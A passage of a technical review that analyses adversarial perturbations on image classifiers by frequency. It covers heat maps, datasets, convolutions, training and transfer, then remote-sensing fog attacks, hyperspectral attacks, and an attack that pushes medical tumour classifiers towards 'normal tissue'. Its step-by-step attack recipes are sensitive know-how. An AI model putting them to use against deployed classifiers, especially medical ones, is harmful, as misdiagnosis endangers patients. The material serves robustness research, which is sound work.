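Guo and colleagues' Carlini-Wagner errors, given earlier, suggest a rough value for $s$. The mean squared error at $r = 1/8$ was about 2.5 times the error at $r = 1$. Mean squared error grows with the square of the perturbation's length, so $1/s$ is about 2.5 and $s$ is about 0.4. The best perturbation in the band is then 1.6 times as long as the best unrestricted one, while random noise in the band is $\sqrt{64 \times 0.4}$, or about 5, times as effective as unrestricted noise. For a colour image 224 pixels wide, an unrestricted random step moves the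 score 1/388 as far as an unrestricted gradient step of the same length. Restricting the random step to the band still only raises this to about 1/77.

These figures are only illustrative, because a deep network's gradient changes as the image changes and the errors are averages over many images. The same calculation at $r = 1/16$ gives a noise gain between 6 and 7, yet Guo and colleagues found that random noise worked best near $r = 1/8$. The linear model better matches their results for natural evolution strategies (NES), which they ran at $r = 1/2$. That band keeps a quarter of the coefficients, so the model predicts that noise can become at most $\sqrt{4} = 2$ times as effective, whatever the value of $s$. In their experiments, the median number of queries fell by a factor of 1.8.

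### Testing one wave at a time

In the linear model, adding a single wave to an image reveals how much of $w$ lies at that wave's frequency. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* applies this idea to deep networks with a diagram called a Fourier heat map. Each test image has the form

$$X \pm v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $U_{i,j}$ is a wave pattern of ℓ2 length 1 and $v$ sets its strength. The Fourier transform of $U_{i,j}$ is zero except at the frequency $(i,j)$ and its mirror image. The team added the wave to each colour channel with a random sign, recorded the model's error rate over many images, and coloured the point $(i,j)$ accordingly. The lowest frequencies are at the centre of the map.

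The waves were strong, with a root-mean-square change of at least 18 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and about 10 on ImageNet. Ordinary models made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, however, the map covers only the central 63 × 63 frequencies, which are waves of about 7 pixels or longer along each axis in a photograph 224 pixels wide. Much of the sensitive region would therefore count as low-frequency under Sharma and colleagues' widest mask, which kept waves of 4.7 pixels or longer.

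A heat map uses no gradient, so it measures the effect of a fixed pattern at each frequency, not the most damaging one. Even so, some fixed waves raised the error rate on ImageNet above 90% while leaving the photographs recognisable. An attacker could add such a wave to any image without studying the model. Tsuzuku and Sato (2019) investigated these single-frequency perturbations at about the same time in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*.

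### Energy in natural images

Natural photographs vary most at low frequencies, and a classifier can learn only from what varies. It may seem to follow that its gradient should also be largest there, but the same fact can point the other way. Suppose that two classes have different average values for each DCT coefficient, and that the coefficients vary independently around those averages, following a bell curve with the same variance in both classes. The best linear classifier then gives each coefficient a weight proportional to

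$$\frac{\text{difference between the class averages}}{\text{variance within a class}} .$$

A large variance at a frequency lowers the weight a classifier gives it, unless the classes also differ a great deal at that frequency. This would explain why ordinary models tolerated the lowest-frequency waves best, as the centre of the heat maps shows. A wave of fixed strength is small compared with the natural variation at those frequencies.

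Higher frequencies also carry useful information. In *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness* (a 2024 conference paper), Zhang, Luo and colleagues filtered ImageNet photographs to bands 15 cycles per image wide and trained a new MobileNet, a small convolutional network, on each band. Every network trained on a band up to 120 cycles reached between 52.8% and 59.8% accuracy, compared with about 73% for a network trained on unfiltered photographs. People could not recognise many of the filtered images.

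An ordinary MobileNet had an accuracy of 11.4% on photographs filtered to the lowest of these bands and at most 0.4% on those filtered to any higher band. When the filter removed only the frequencies below 25 cycles, its accuracy fell to 4.3%, although a network trained on such images reached 70.6%. Ordinary training therefore creates a dependence on low frequencies that the task does not require. This dependence does not show how the network responds to small perturbations, because deleting a band changes an image much more than perturbing it does, particularly when the band holds most of the image's energy.

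Liu and colleagues' sensitivity curves, described earlier, are a more direct test. The curves closely followed the variance of image coefficients for a vision transformer, but hardly at all in the brightness channel of a ResNet-50. Both models classify natural photographs, so the energy in those photographs cannot by itself determine which frequencies a model is sensitive to.

### Differences between datasets

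*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* argues that the frequencies to which classifiers are sensitive depend on the dataset. Part of its evidence is the gradient of a model's highest class score with respect to the perturbation. The team took the DCT of this gradient during a PGD attack and averaged it over each validation set. For an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the gradient was strongest towards the high frequencies. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, it was strongest at low to middle frequencies.

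The team then restricted the attack to one DCT frequency at a time. High-frequency attacks succeeded more often against the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, while low-frequency attacks succeeded more often against an adversarially trained one. On the other two datasets, adversarial training improved robustness at all frequencies without reversing the pattern. The attack's signed steps spread some energy to other frequencies, but gradients from an ℓ2 attack showed the same differences between datasets.

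The pattern also held for VGG-16 and for ImageNet photographs shrunk to smaller sizes. The shrinking test weakens the explanation that Sharma and colleagues' mask did not help on CIFAR-10 because the images are small. It doesn't fully explain their result, though, because the model they attacked was adversarially trained, and such CIFAR-10 models are most vulnerable at low frequencies. The linear model shows that both results can hold, because a band can have the most energy per coefficient and still contain only part of the gradient, so an attack confined to it loses strength.

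Datasets differ in many ways, so pointing to the dataset does not yet explain the sensitivity. To narrow down the cause, the team trained 36 models per dataset with a random share of the coefficients deleted from one of four frequency bands in the training images. Deleting 90% of the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest band made little or no difference except on CIFAR-10. Models thus seem to be sensitive to the frequencies that are hard to replace when learning a particular dataset. Three datasets, two of them derived from the same collection, are a narrow basis for a general rule.

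### Local convolutions

A convolutional layer applies one small filter, often 3 × 3 pixels, at every position in the image. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* that these small filters bias what a network learns towards high frequencies. They start from the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a pattern confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow range of frequencies. For example, the three-pixel average from the first section is a blur but still passes a third of the finest wave, while an average over 31 pixels passes only 1/31.

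In a network without nonlinear steps, the filters combine into a single filter. Its strength at each frequency is the product of the individual filters' strengths, so adding layers can magnify a preference for certain frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues offer a proof that smaller filters shift this combined filter towards high frequencies, but the proof outline relies on an upper bound, which allows the shift but does not by itself guarantee it. The shift did appear in networks they trained on grey CIFAR-10 images with filters from 3 to 32 pixels wide. Smaller filters gave the learned weights a larger share of high-frequency energy, especially in deeper layers.

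One experiment tested what the networks could learn by planting a different artificial signal in the images of each class. Each signal occupied low, middle or high frequencies, with strengths chosen to make the three versions comparably difficult. The table gives test accuracy for linear networks with three hidden layers. Without a planted signal, linear networks scored roughly 35% to 41%.

| Type of layer | Low-frequency signal | Middle | High |
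|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutions | 100.0% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Convolutions as wide as the image | 100.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Small filters, different at each position | 100.0% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 100.0% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

All four networks learned the low-frequency signal, but only the one with small convolutions made full use of the other signals. The third row shows that to do this, a network must both use small filters and apply the same filter everywhere.

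Vision transformers, which use almost no convolutions, gave a similar result. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10 to about 80% accuracy and compared them with a ResNet-18 stopped at about the same accuracy. PGD perturbations for the transformers had more low-frequency energy than those for the ResNet. Using larger image patches lowered the frequencies further. Giving each patch its own weights in the first layer also lowered them, and this change removed the part of the transformer most like a convolution.

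The frequency profiles of learned weights and perturbations had rank correlations of only 0.24 to 0.35, although in theory the perturbations in a linear network should be proportional to the weights. The signed steps of the attack may account for some of the mismatch. The dataset also matters. Networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little useful fine detail, showed no difference between architectures. Small filters do not always make a network most sensitive to high frequencies, since the ImageNet models with low-to-middle-frequency gradients in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* were convolutional.

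Models with smoother perturbations were no safer. PGD succeeded on at least 99.7% of the images for every architecture tested, including transformers. Architecture affected the frequencies of the perturbations but hardly changed how often the attack worked at that budget.

### Training method

Two networks with the same architecture and dataset can have very different heat maps. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained on images with added Gaussian noise and one trained adversarially. Both kinds of training made the network much more robust to high-frequency waves and somewhat less robust to the lowest-frequency ones.

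A test with random noise of fixed ℓ2 length confirmed the trade-off. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, in a central square three frequencies wide, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the other two networks. At high frequencies, the other two networks did far better. The trade-off also appeared with natural image changes. Under the most severe contrast reduction, which mainly alters low frequencies, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

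The proposed explanation is that such training discourages reliance on fine detail, so the network relies more on coarse content and makes more errors when that content changes. For adversarial training, the evidence comes mainly from CIFAR-10, because the ImageNet heat maps compare an ordinary network with networks trained on noise or on varied image transformations. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* disputes that adversarial training generally moves sensitivity from high to low frequencies. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, the gradients were already concentrated at low frequencies before adversarial training, which only concentrated them further.

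The dataset also affected which training perturbations were useful. As that team gave low frequencies more weight in the perturbations used for adversarial training, robustness on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet generally rose while accuracy on clean images fell. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then dropped steeply, because the training perturbations put too little weight on the high frequencies that matter for that dataset. ImageNet models also lost robustness when the lower half of the frequency range received 90% of the weight, probably because they are also sensitive to middle frequencies.

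Frequency does not fully describe what a network learns from training. The heat-map experiments included a network trained on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as artificial fog but arranged differently in the image. This network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, as expected, but worse at classifying foggy images. In the thickest fog its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network.

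### Vulnerability outside a single band

Zhang and colleagues tested whether one frequency band is responsible for adversarial vulnerability by applying a frequency mask to the gradient at each step of PGD. If one band were responsible, attacks on the others should mostly fail. They attacked the ordinary MobileNet in bands defined by distance from zero frequency, so bands of equal width contain more coefficients at higher frequencies. The table adds an approximate coefficient count for each colour channel, calculated from the band's area.

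| Attacked band, cycles per image | Coefficients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 700 | 17.5% |
| 15–30 | 2,100 | 4.8% |
| 75–90 | 7,800 | 3.0% |
| 0–45 | 6,400 | 1.3% |
| 60–75 | 6,400 | 3.6% |

The lowest band probably seems the safest because it is small, with a third as many coefficients as the next band and less than a tenth as many as the band from 75 to 90 cycles. In the last two rows, which compare bands of equal size that do not overlap, the low-frequency attack did slightly more damage, though either attack left the network almost useless. The bands are not perfectly separate because the sign function and the pixel limit spread some energy outside each one.

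Zhang and colleagues also claim that low-frequency attacks disturb features at every frequency, while high-frequency attacks hardly affect low-frequency features. For this claim, they used a version of the attack without the sign function or the pixel limit. This version keeps the perturbation inside its frequency band but fixes only the average size of each step, so individual pixels can change by more than the nominal budget. The claim also relies on a handful of example images.

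Training a network on low frequencies alone did not protect it from low-frequency attacks. The MobileNet trained on the lowest band classified 58.6% of clean filtered images correctly, but only 0.3% when attacked in that band, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The two networks were given different images, but the result is evidence against the idea that coarse features are inherently robust.

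*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. The test used 400 multiple-choice questions and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. PGD succeeded 81.3% of the time without a frequency restriction, 79.0% when restricted to low frequencies and 82.3% when restricted to high ones. With 400 questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

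Wani and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive across frequencies. The attacks show that neither band is safe, but they are a weak test of whether the bands are equally sensitive, because an attacker with access to the gradient and a large perturbation budget can succeed in a band that holds only a modest share of the gradient's energy. The paper also does not specify where it divides low from high frequencies, so the two bands may differ greatly in size. Random noise in either band changed about half of the answers, a surprisingly large share given that rotating the image changed only 12% in the paper's main tests.

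A different challenge comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, who asked whether a change in frequency reliance makes a network robust. They began with ResNet-18 networks that Shao's earlier work had made more robust by "neural guidance", meaning that training also pushed the networks' internal features towards recorded activity in a region of the human visual system. Shao and colleagues measured where the energy of PGD perturbations lay for each network and compared it with the network's robustness:

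| Frequencies, cycles per image | Wave length in pixels | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | Over 64 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | 16–32 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 4–8 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | 2–4 | −0.81 |

The relationship varies unevenly with frequency. More energy below 3.5 cycles was associated with greater robustness, but more energy between 7 and 14 cycles with less. The near-perfect correlation at 28 to 56 cycles is striking because people rely on this range to recognise objects.

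Shao and colleagues then tried to make networks robust by directly changing which frequency bands they relied on. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they preserved one band and scrambled the phase of the others. Phase determines where the crests of each wave fall, so scrambling it destroys shapes but leaves the energy at each frequency unchanged. Perturbations computed against the networks trained on these images shifted towards the preserved band, as intended.

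Favouring the 28-to-56 band made the networks less robust, and favouring it more strongly reduced robustness further. Favouring low frequencies gave at best a modest improvement, even though it changed the frequency profile much more than neural guidance had. Favouring both also made the networks less robust than an ordinary network. The frequency preferences that correlated with robustness were therefore not sufficient to cause it. Shao and colleagues suggest that the altered frequency profile is a by-product of learning features closer to those of human vision.

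Their intervention has limits, since training on scrambled images may change more than which frequencies a network uses. They also note that constraints built into the architecture might work differently from altered training images. Still, the experiment gives reason not to treat a smoother perturbation as evidence that a model is robust, or as the cause of its robustness.

### From sensitivity to transfer

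Most of this evidence concerns how one model responds to perturbations, often ones computed on that model. Transfer also requires two models to respond in the same direction. The linear model separates the two conditions. Let $a$ be the surrogate's gradient and $b$ the target's, with an angle $\theta$ between them. A perturbation of length 1 along $a$ changes the target's score by $\|b\|\cos\theta$. After a frequency mask, and with the length restored to 1, the change is

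$$\|b\|\,\sqrt{s_b}\,\cos\theta_B ,$$

where $s_b$ is the band's share of the target's gradient energy and $\theta_B$ is the angle between the parts of the two gradients inside the band. The mask helps transfer when $\sqrt{s_b}\cos\theta_B$ is greater than $\cos\theta$. High sensitivity in the band is not enough if the models disagree there.

When Sharma and colleagues attacked NasNet, the low-frequency mask slightly weakened the attack with an ordinary Inception v3 as the surrogate, but made it almost five times as successful with an adversarially trained Inception v3. NasNet's sensitivity to each frequency, including $s_b$, was the same in both cases. In the linear picture, the reversal must therefore come from the angles, which means that the adversarially trained surrogate agreed with NasNet much better at low frequencies than it did overall.

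Of the four explanations, only the training method varied along with the transfer result. The energy of natural images, the dataset and the use of convolutions did not change between the two tests, so they cannot explain this reversal. They are explanations of sensitivity, not transfer. Common training images may help to explain why different models agree, but the experiments on images and datasets did not measure that agreement. The evidence connecting the training method to transfer is also indirect, because the heat maps measure each model's sensitivity separately and do not measure the angle between two models' gradients.

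Architecture could affect transfer when the surrogate and target are of different kinds. If a transformer has more of its gradient energy at low frequencies than a convolutional network, as Ortega Caro and colleagues' perturbations suggest, then $s_b$ is larger for the transformer and a low-frequency mask weakens the attack less. This is consistent with Shaar and colleagues' finding that smooth perturbations from a ResNet had their clearest advantage on transformer-type targets, although their attack also differed from its rivals in ways other than frequency.

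## Attacks on remote-sensing and hyperspectral classifiers

Classifiers for aerial and satellite images usually label either whole scenes or individual pixels, two tasks that *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Huang and Hu, 2026) distinguishes. A scene classifier gives an entire image one label, such as "harbour" or "forest", much as an ImageNet model does. Most hyperspectral classifiers label each pixel using its spectrum and a small patch of its surroundings. A scene image can contain smooth patterns tens of pixels wide, while a patch may be only nine pixels across.

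### Optimised fog

Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, attack scene classifiers with artificial fog. Their method, FogFool, starts from Perlin noise, which computer-graphics artists use to draw clouds and smoke:

1. The attacker lays a square grid over the image and draws a random vector $g$ at each grid point.
2. At every pixel, each of the four surrounding grid points contributes the value $g \cdot d$, where $d$ is the offset from the grid point to the pixel.
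3. The attacker blends the four values with weights that follow $\mathrm{fade}(t) = 6t^5 - 15t^4 + 10t^3$, as $t$ runs from 0 to 1 across the grid cell.
4. The attacker adds six such layers. Each has twice the spatial frequency of the one before and half its strength.

The fade function's slope and curvature are both zero at $t=0$ and $t=1$, so neighbouring cells join without a seam and the fog is smooth. Each finer layer has half the strength of the one before it and therefore a quarter of the energy, so the coarsest layer carries about 75% of the total energy and the two coarsest together carry about 94%.

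The result is a fog mask $C$ with values between 0 and 1. At the default settings, the attacker lightens the mask slightly and blends it with the photograph $x$:

$$x' = 0.6\,(0.8\,C + 0.2) + 0.4\,x = 0.4\,x + 0.48\,C + 0.12 .$$

The attacker then optimises $C$ for 20 iterations. Each iteration moves every mask value by 1/255 in the direction of the accumulated gradient's sign, then blurs the mask with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation 0.7 pixels. The Perlin noise therefore supplies only the mask's starting values.

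Zhuang and colleagues call the resulting perturbations mid-to-low-frequency but do not measure their frequencies. The attack's settings allow a rough estimate. One pass of the blur preserves more than half the strength of waves longer than about 4 pixels, but the attack blurs early updates up to 20 times. A pattern added with the same sign at every step keeps half its strength only if its wavelength exceeds about 11 pixels. This threshold lies between those of Sharma and colleagues' widest low-frequency mask (4.7 pixels) and Guo and colleagues' cutoff at $r=1/8$ (17 pixels).

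The fog also reduces the photograph's contrast to 40% of its original level at both high and low frequencies, so the total change is not purely low-frequency. The change is also far larger than the usual perturbation budgets allow, since a black pixel under fog of $C = 0.5$ brightens by 92 steps out of 255. Yet without optimisation, fog of this density left most networks with over 90% of their clean accuracy.

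Most of the damage therefore comes from the optimised part, which is much smaller. Twenty steps of 1/255, scaled by 0.48, change the image by at most about 10 brightness levels. On a photograph at 40% contrast, a change of 10 levels stands out as much as one of 24 would on the original. This makes FogFool hard to compare fairly with pixel-norm attacks. Zhuang and colleagues set no $\varepsilon$ for their own attack and do not state the budgets of the attacks they compare it with.

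### Transfer and image degradation

Zhuang and colleagues tested FogFool on two collections of overhead images. UC Merced has 2,100 images in 21 classes, and NWPU-RESISC45 has 31,500 in 45, from which they removed the "cloud" class. With full access to the target model, FogFool had an average untargeted success rate of 96.8% on UC Merced and 99.96% on NWPU-RESISC45, compared with 99.8% and 99.97% for PGD. The restriction to fog made the white-box attack slightly weaker, although the paper's abstract suggests it made the attack stronger.

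To test transfer, the attacker computed perturbations on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 together, then applied them to five other networks. None of the models had a defence. The table compares FogFool with MIM and with TIM, which blurs its gradient.

| Unseen network | UC Merced: MIM | TIM | FogFool | NWPU: MIM | TIM | FogFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 12.4% | 19.4% | 44.2% | 26.9% | 48.4% | 74.6% |
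| VGG-16 | 24.5% | 40.6% | 41.8% | 49.8% | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 39.5% | 61.8% | 56.8% | 72.9% | 87.0% | 89.1% |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.1% | 62.4% | 56.5% | 73.2% | 87.6% | 91.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 63.0% | 68.9% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 84.6% | 87.5% |
| Average | 35.1% | 50.6% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 76.3% | 83.7% |

FogFool had the highest average in the transfer test on both collections, but on UC Merced its lead came entirely from AlexNet, a network from 2012. On the other four networks, TIM averaged 58.4% and FogFool 53.4%. On NWPU-RESISC45, FogFool beat TIM by 26 points on AlexNet and by two to four points on the others. Unoptimised fog may be enough to make AlexNet misclassify images, but the transfer test did not include it.

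Blurring the gradient, as TIM does, raised MIM's average by 15 to 19 points. In Wang, Gao and Xu's ImageNet tests, also on undefended targets, TIM did worse than MIM. This may be because classifiers of overhead scenes share more coarse features than ImageNet models do, but the two experiments also used different surrogates and targets, and neither applied a frequency mask.

Zhuang and colleagues attribute FogFool's transfer to how it shifts the networks' internal features. They scored the similarity of these shifts between surrogates and targets from 0 to 1. On NWPU-RESISC45, FogFool averaged 0.449 and the best rival 0.382, but on UC Merced the two were practically equal (0.3944 and 0.3942). The measure does not explain FogFool's largest lead in transfer, which was for AlexNet on NWPU-RESISC45, because three of the seven rivals scored higher on similarity there.

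FogFool's other claimed advantage is that it survives image degradation. JPEG compression at quality 50 reduced its success rate on a ResNet-50 from 96.6% to 30.1%, two points above AutoAttack, which fell to 28.1%. PGD fell to 21.6%. Compression at this quality barely alters smooth fog, so the drop suggests that the attack depended partly on finer adjustments to the mask.

FogFool did much better against a defence that discards half the pixels at random and rebuilds the image with a preference for flat areas. On a DenseNet-121, it kept a success rate of 68.3%, compared with 22.8% for AutoAttack and 23.8% for PGD. Some of FogFool's successes may not be due to its optimisation, because a network might misread any foggy image that has lost half its pixels. Zhuang and colleagues do not report results for ordinary fog under the same defence.

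### An earlier baseline for remote sensing

The transfer test compared FogFool only with attacks from research on ordinary photographs. Remote sensing already had its own baseline, Xu and Ghamisi's *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2022), which Zhuang and colleagues credit with pioneering the subject and establishing a benchmark for black-box attacks. In that paper, "universal" means that one altered image fools many models, whereas Deng and Karam use the word for a single perturbation used for every image.

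Xu and Ghamisi's Mixup-Attack targets weaknesses that different networks share. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it does so by disturbing the features in an early layer of the surrogate. This mechanism does not depend on smoothness, so comparing it with FogFool would have helped show whether fog transfers because it is smooth. The comparison could also have measured how much fog adds to the best existing attack for overhead images.

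### Low frequency in a nine-pixel patch

A hyperspectral classifier might label a pixel from a 9 × 9 patch with 200 wavelength bands, which contains 81 × 200 = 16,200 values. A two-dimensional DCT of one band gives 81 spatial coefficients, and a one-dimensional DCT of one pixel's spectrum gives 200 coefficients along the wavelength axis.

"Low spatial frequency" is a coarse category in a 9×9-pixel patch. The slowest non-constant wave repeats every 18 pixels, so the patch holds only half of it. A frequency ratio of 1/8 kept 784 coefficients per channel in a 224-pixel photograph, but it keeps only one here, the patch average. Even Sharma and colleagues' widest low-frequency mask, translated into pixels, would keep only 16 of the patch's 81 coefficients.

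The wavelength axis leaves more room. Keeping the lowest eighth of its frequencies leaves 25 coefficients, with the finest wave repeating about every 17 bands. An attacker can impose either restriction without the other:

| Restriction on the perturbation | Spatial coefficients | Wavelength coefficients | Values to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 200 | 16,200 |
| Lowest third along each spatial axis | 9 | 200 | 1,800 |
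| Lowest eighth along wavelength | 81 | 25 | 2,025 |
| Both | 9 | 25 | 225 |
| Patch average only | 1 | 200 | 200 |

In the last row, the perturbation is as smooth as possible in space, but the attacker still chooses 200 values freely, one per band. Together they form a spectrum that is added to the whole patch and can vary sharply from band to band. The classifier uses spectra to tell materials apart, so a spatial restriction alone may still let the attacker change most of the information that the classification depends on.

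A perturbation that varies smoothly across the whole scene can be nearly constant within the patch a classifier receives. A wave 100 pixels long changes very little across nine pixels. Limiting an attack to the scene's low frequencies is therefore close to the case in the last row of the table, unless the attacker keeps the waves short enough to vary within a patch.

Low frequencies had already lost their advantage on photographs 32 pixels wide, so they are unlikely to have one on a patch nine pixels wide. Unlike the attacks by Guo and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues, none of the hyperspectral attacks below selects a band of low spatial DCT coefficients, so they provide only indirect evidence about low-frequency attacks.

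### The 3D structure-invariant attack

Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the 2026 query attack) aim for better transfer between hyperspectral classifiers. Like Long and colleagues, they show the surrogate many altered copies of the input, but they alter blocks of the cube instead of DCT coefficients. Each of the attack's 20 iterations has these steps:

1. Make ten copies of the current example.
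2. Cut each copy at random positions into 3 × 3 blocks in space and 3 along wavelength, which makes 27 blocks.
3. Apply a randomly chosen operation to each block. The ten operations include shifts, flips, rotation, rescaling, added noise and a DCT-based change.
4. Give the copies to the surrogate and average the gradients of the loss.
5. Add the average to the momentum, move every value by 2/255 according to the momentum's sign, and clip the total change to $\varepsilon$.

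The blocks keep their positions relative to one another, hence the name "structure-invariant". Most of the loss comes from one of the surrogate's middle layers:

$$L = \sum_k W_k\,\frac{\sum_i (A_{k,i} - \lambda X_{k,i})^2}{\sum_i \big(|A_{k,i}| + |\lambda X_{k,i}|\big)} + \eta\,L_{\mathrm{CE}} .$$

$X_{k,i}$ and $A_{k,i}$ are the values of feature channel $k$ for the clean and attacked examples, and $W_k$ is that channel's share of the total variance. $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, with a weight of $\eta = 0.03$. Because $\lambda = 1.2$, the attack tends to suppress the features that the clean example activates. At the start $A = X$, so each difference is $-0.2X$. Lowering a positive feature immediately makes this difference larger in magnitude, whereas raising it would first shrink the difference to zero.

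Nothing in this procedure makes the perturbation smooth in space or along wavelength, because the final step takes the sign of each value separately, as MIM does. (Liu and colleagues write the limit as an ℓ1 norm, but clipping each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original imposes an ℓ∞ limit.)

They tested the attack on HoustonU 2018 (48 bands), Pavia University (103 bands) and Indian Pines (200 bands), with a 32 × 32 patch around each labelled pixel. The table shows the average overall accuracy of four unseen networks on adversarial examples computed on a VGG-11, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. All the attacks use momentum. SIA is an earlier attack that divides the image into blocks only along the spatial dimensions.

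| Attack | Houston, 0.01 | Houston, 0.03 | Pavia, 0.01 | Pavia, 0.03 | Indian Pines, 0.01 | Indian Pines, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| MIM | 89.0% | 61.8% | 72.5% | 48.9% | 99.8% | 93.5% |
| Uniform blocks (Shi and colleagues) | 87.4% | 60.8% | 71.2% | 39.4% | 99.8% | 89.8% |
| SIA | 69.7% | 23.8% | 63.4% | 33.1% | 99.7% | 83.9% |
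| 3D structure-invariant | 66.0% | 24.8% | 60.5% | 22.7% | 99.7% | 75.1% |

The 3D attack was much stronger than MIM at both budgets on Houston and Pavia. Its advantage over SIA was smaller and disappeared on Houston at the 0.03 budget. In a separate test, cutting blocks along wavelength as well as in space improved transfer by about 4 points on one scene and 6 on another. Varying the input along wavelength therefore helps the attacker, although it does not make the perturbation smooth.

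On Indian Pines, a perturbation budget of 0.01 had practically no effect on the unseen networks. The crops have very similar spectra, and Liu and colleagues suggest that different networks rely on different short stretches of them, so the networks' gradients point in different directions. In the linear model of the previous section, this corresponds to a large angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, though they do not report measuring that angle.

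Overall accuracy also hides what happens to rare classes. Huang and Hu note that one corn class in Indian Pines has 1,428 samples, while oats has 20. On Houston, the 3D attack at 0.03 lowered a ResNet-18's overall accuracy to 23.5% and its average per-class accuracy to 9.3%.

### Uniform blocks in space and wavelength

Of these attacks, the one in the third row of the table is the closest to a low-frequency restriction. Shi and colleagues published it in 2023 as a universal object-level attack. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the attacker groups neighbouring pixels into small regions and the bands into clusters. Within each region, the perturbation must then have a single value across all the pixels and all the bands in a cluster.

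In Liu and colleagues' tests, each region covered four pixels, so a 32 × 32 patch had about 256 regions instead of 1,024 pixels. This makes the perturbation coarser in space but not smooth, because adjacent regions can still take opposite signs. If regions two pixels wide alternate in sign, the pattern repeats every four pixels, which is slightly too fine for Sharma and colleagues' widest low-frequency mask. The bands in a cluster also don't have to be neighbours, so the altered spectrum may still jump from one band to the next.

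The comparison with MIM gives a rough test of whether coarseness helps. Two surrogates and three scenes give six comparisons of average accuracy at a budget of 0.03. Relative to MIM, uniform blocks lowered the unseen networks' accuracy in five of them, by 1.0 to 9.5 points, and raised it by 0.4 points in the sixth. On the surrogates, the blocks weakened the attack in four of the six cases. A restriction that weakens the attack on the surrogate can therefore still improve transfer. But the blocks are coarse both in space and along wavelength, so the experiment cannot show which kind of coarseness helped.

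In another test, which concerns only the wavelength axis, Liu and colleagues averaged each attacked spectrum over seven adjacent bands before classifying it. This reduces a perturbation that alternates in sign from one band to the next to one seventh of its size. The table gives the mean accuracy of the same four networks at a budget of 0.03, before and after averaging.

| Attack | Houston | Pavia | Indian Pines |
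|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 61.8% → 63.1% | 48.9% → 55.0% | 93.5% → 92.2% |
| Uniform blocks | 60.8% → 61.8% | 39.4% → 43.1% | 89.8% → 86.3% |
| 3D structure-invariant | 24.8% → 25.8% | 22.7% → 30.5% | 75.1% → 75.4% |

Averaging over bands restored at most eight points of accuracy. MIM and the 3D attack can alternate between bands, but the part of their perturbations that transfers seems to vary slowly with wavelength. However, averaging could itself cause mistakes that hide some of the recovery, and Liu and colleagues do not report the accuracy on clean spectra after averaging. On Indian Pines, two of the three attacks became slightly more effective after averaging.

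### An attack on medical images

Hyperspectral classifiers are also used to distinguish tumours from healthy areas in images of living tissue. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral Spatial Dependencies*, argue that these images need their own attack. This is because neighbouring pixels of tissue may belong to different classes, whereas a patch of farmland usually contains one crop, and the classifier has to combine the tissue pixels at several scales.

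The attack works on 11 × 11 patches. At each iteration, the attacker computes the gradient, gives more weight to the most informative pixels and bands, and averages the weighted gradient over a small square window around each pixel. The attacker then moves the image against this average, towards the label "normal tissue". Next, the attacker shrinks the image, applies the gradient at the smaller size, enlarges the result and adds the difference to the image, repeating this at several sizes.

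The attack is partly low-frequency in the spatial dimensions. Averaging the gradient over a window and applying it to a shrunken image both favour smooth patterns. But shrinking and enlarging an image removes fine, high-frequency detail even without an attack, so the perturbation from the second step also contains this detail with its sign reversed.

The attack does not average across neighbouring bands, so it does not itself keep the altered spectra smooth. They might become smooth indirectly, because Gu and colleagues compress each spectrum into 20 principal components before classifying it. If the attacker changes these components, every change to the spectrum is a mixture of 20 fixed curves and can be no rougher than those curves.

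The experiments covered brain and bile-duct tissue, with a stated ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. On bile-duct images, the attack left four ordinary classifiers with 9% to 14% accuracy on cancerous pixels, compared with 13% to 29% under Shi and colleagues' attack. A fifth classifier had 33% accuracy under the attack and 46% under Shi and colleagues'. All five still labelled every normal pixel correctly, as expected from an attack that pushes predictions towards "normal". The gradients apparently came from the classifier under attack, so these are white-box results.

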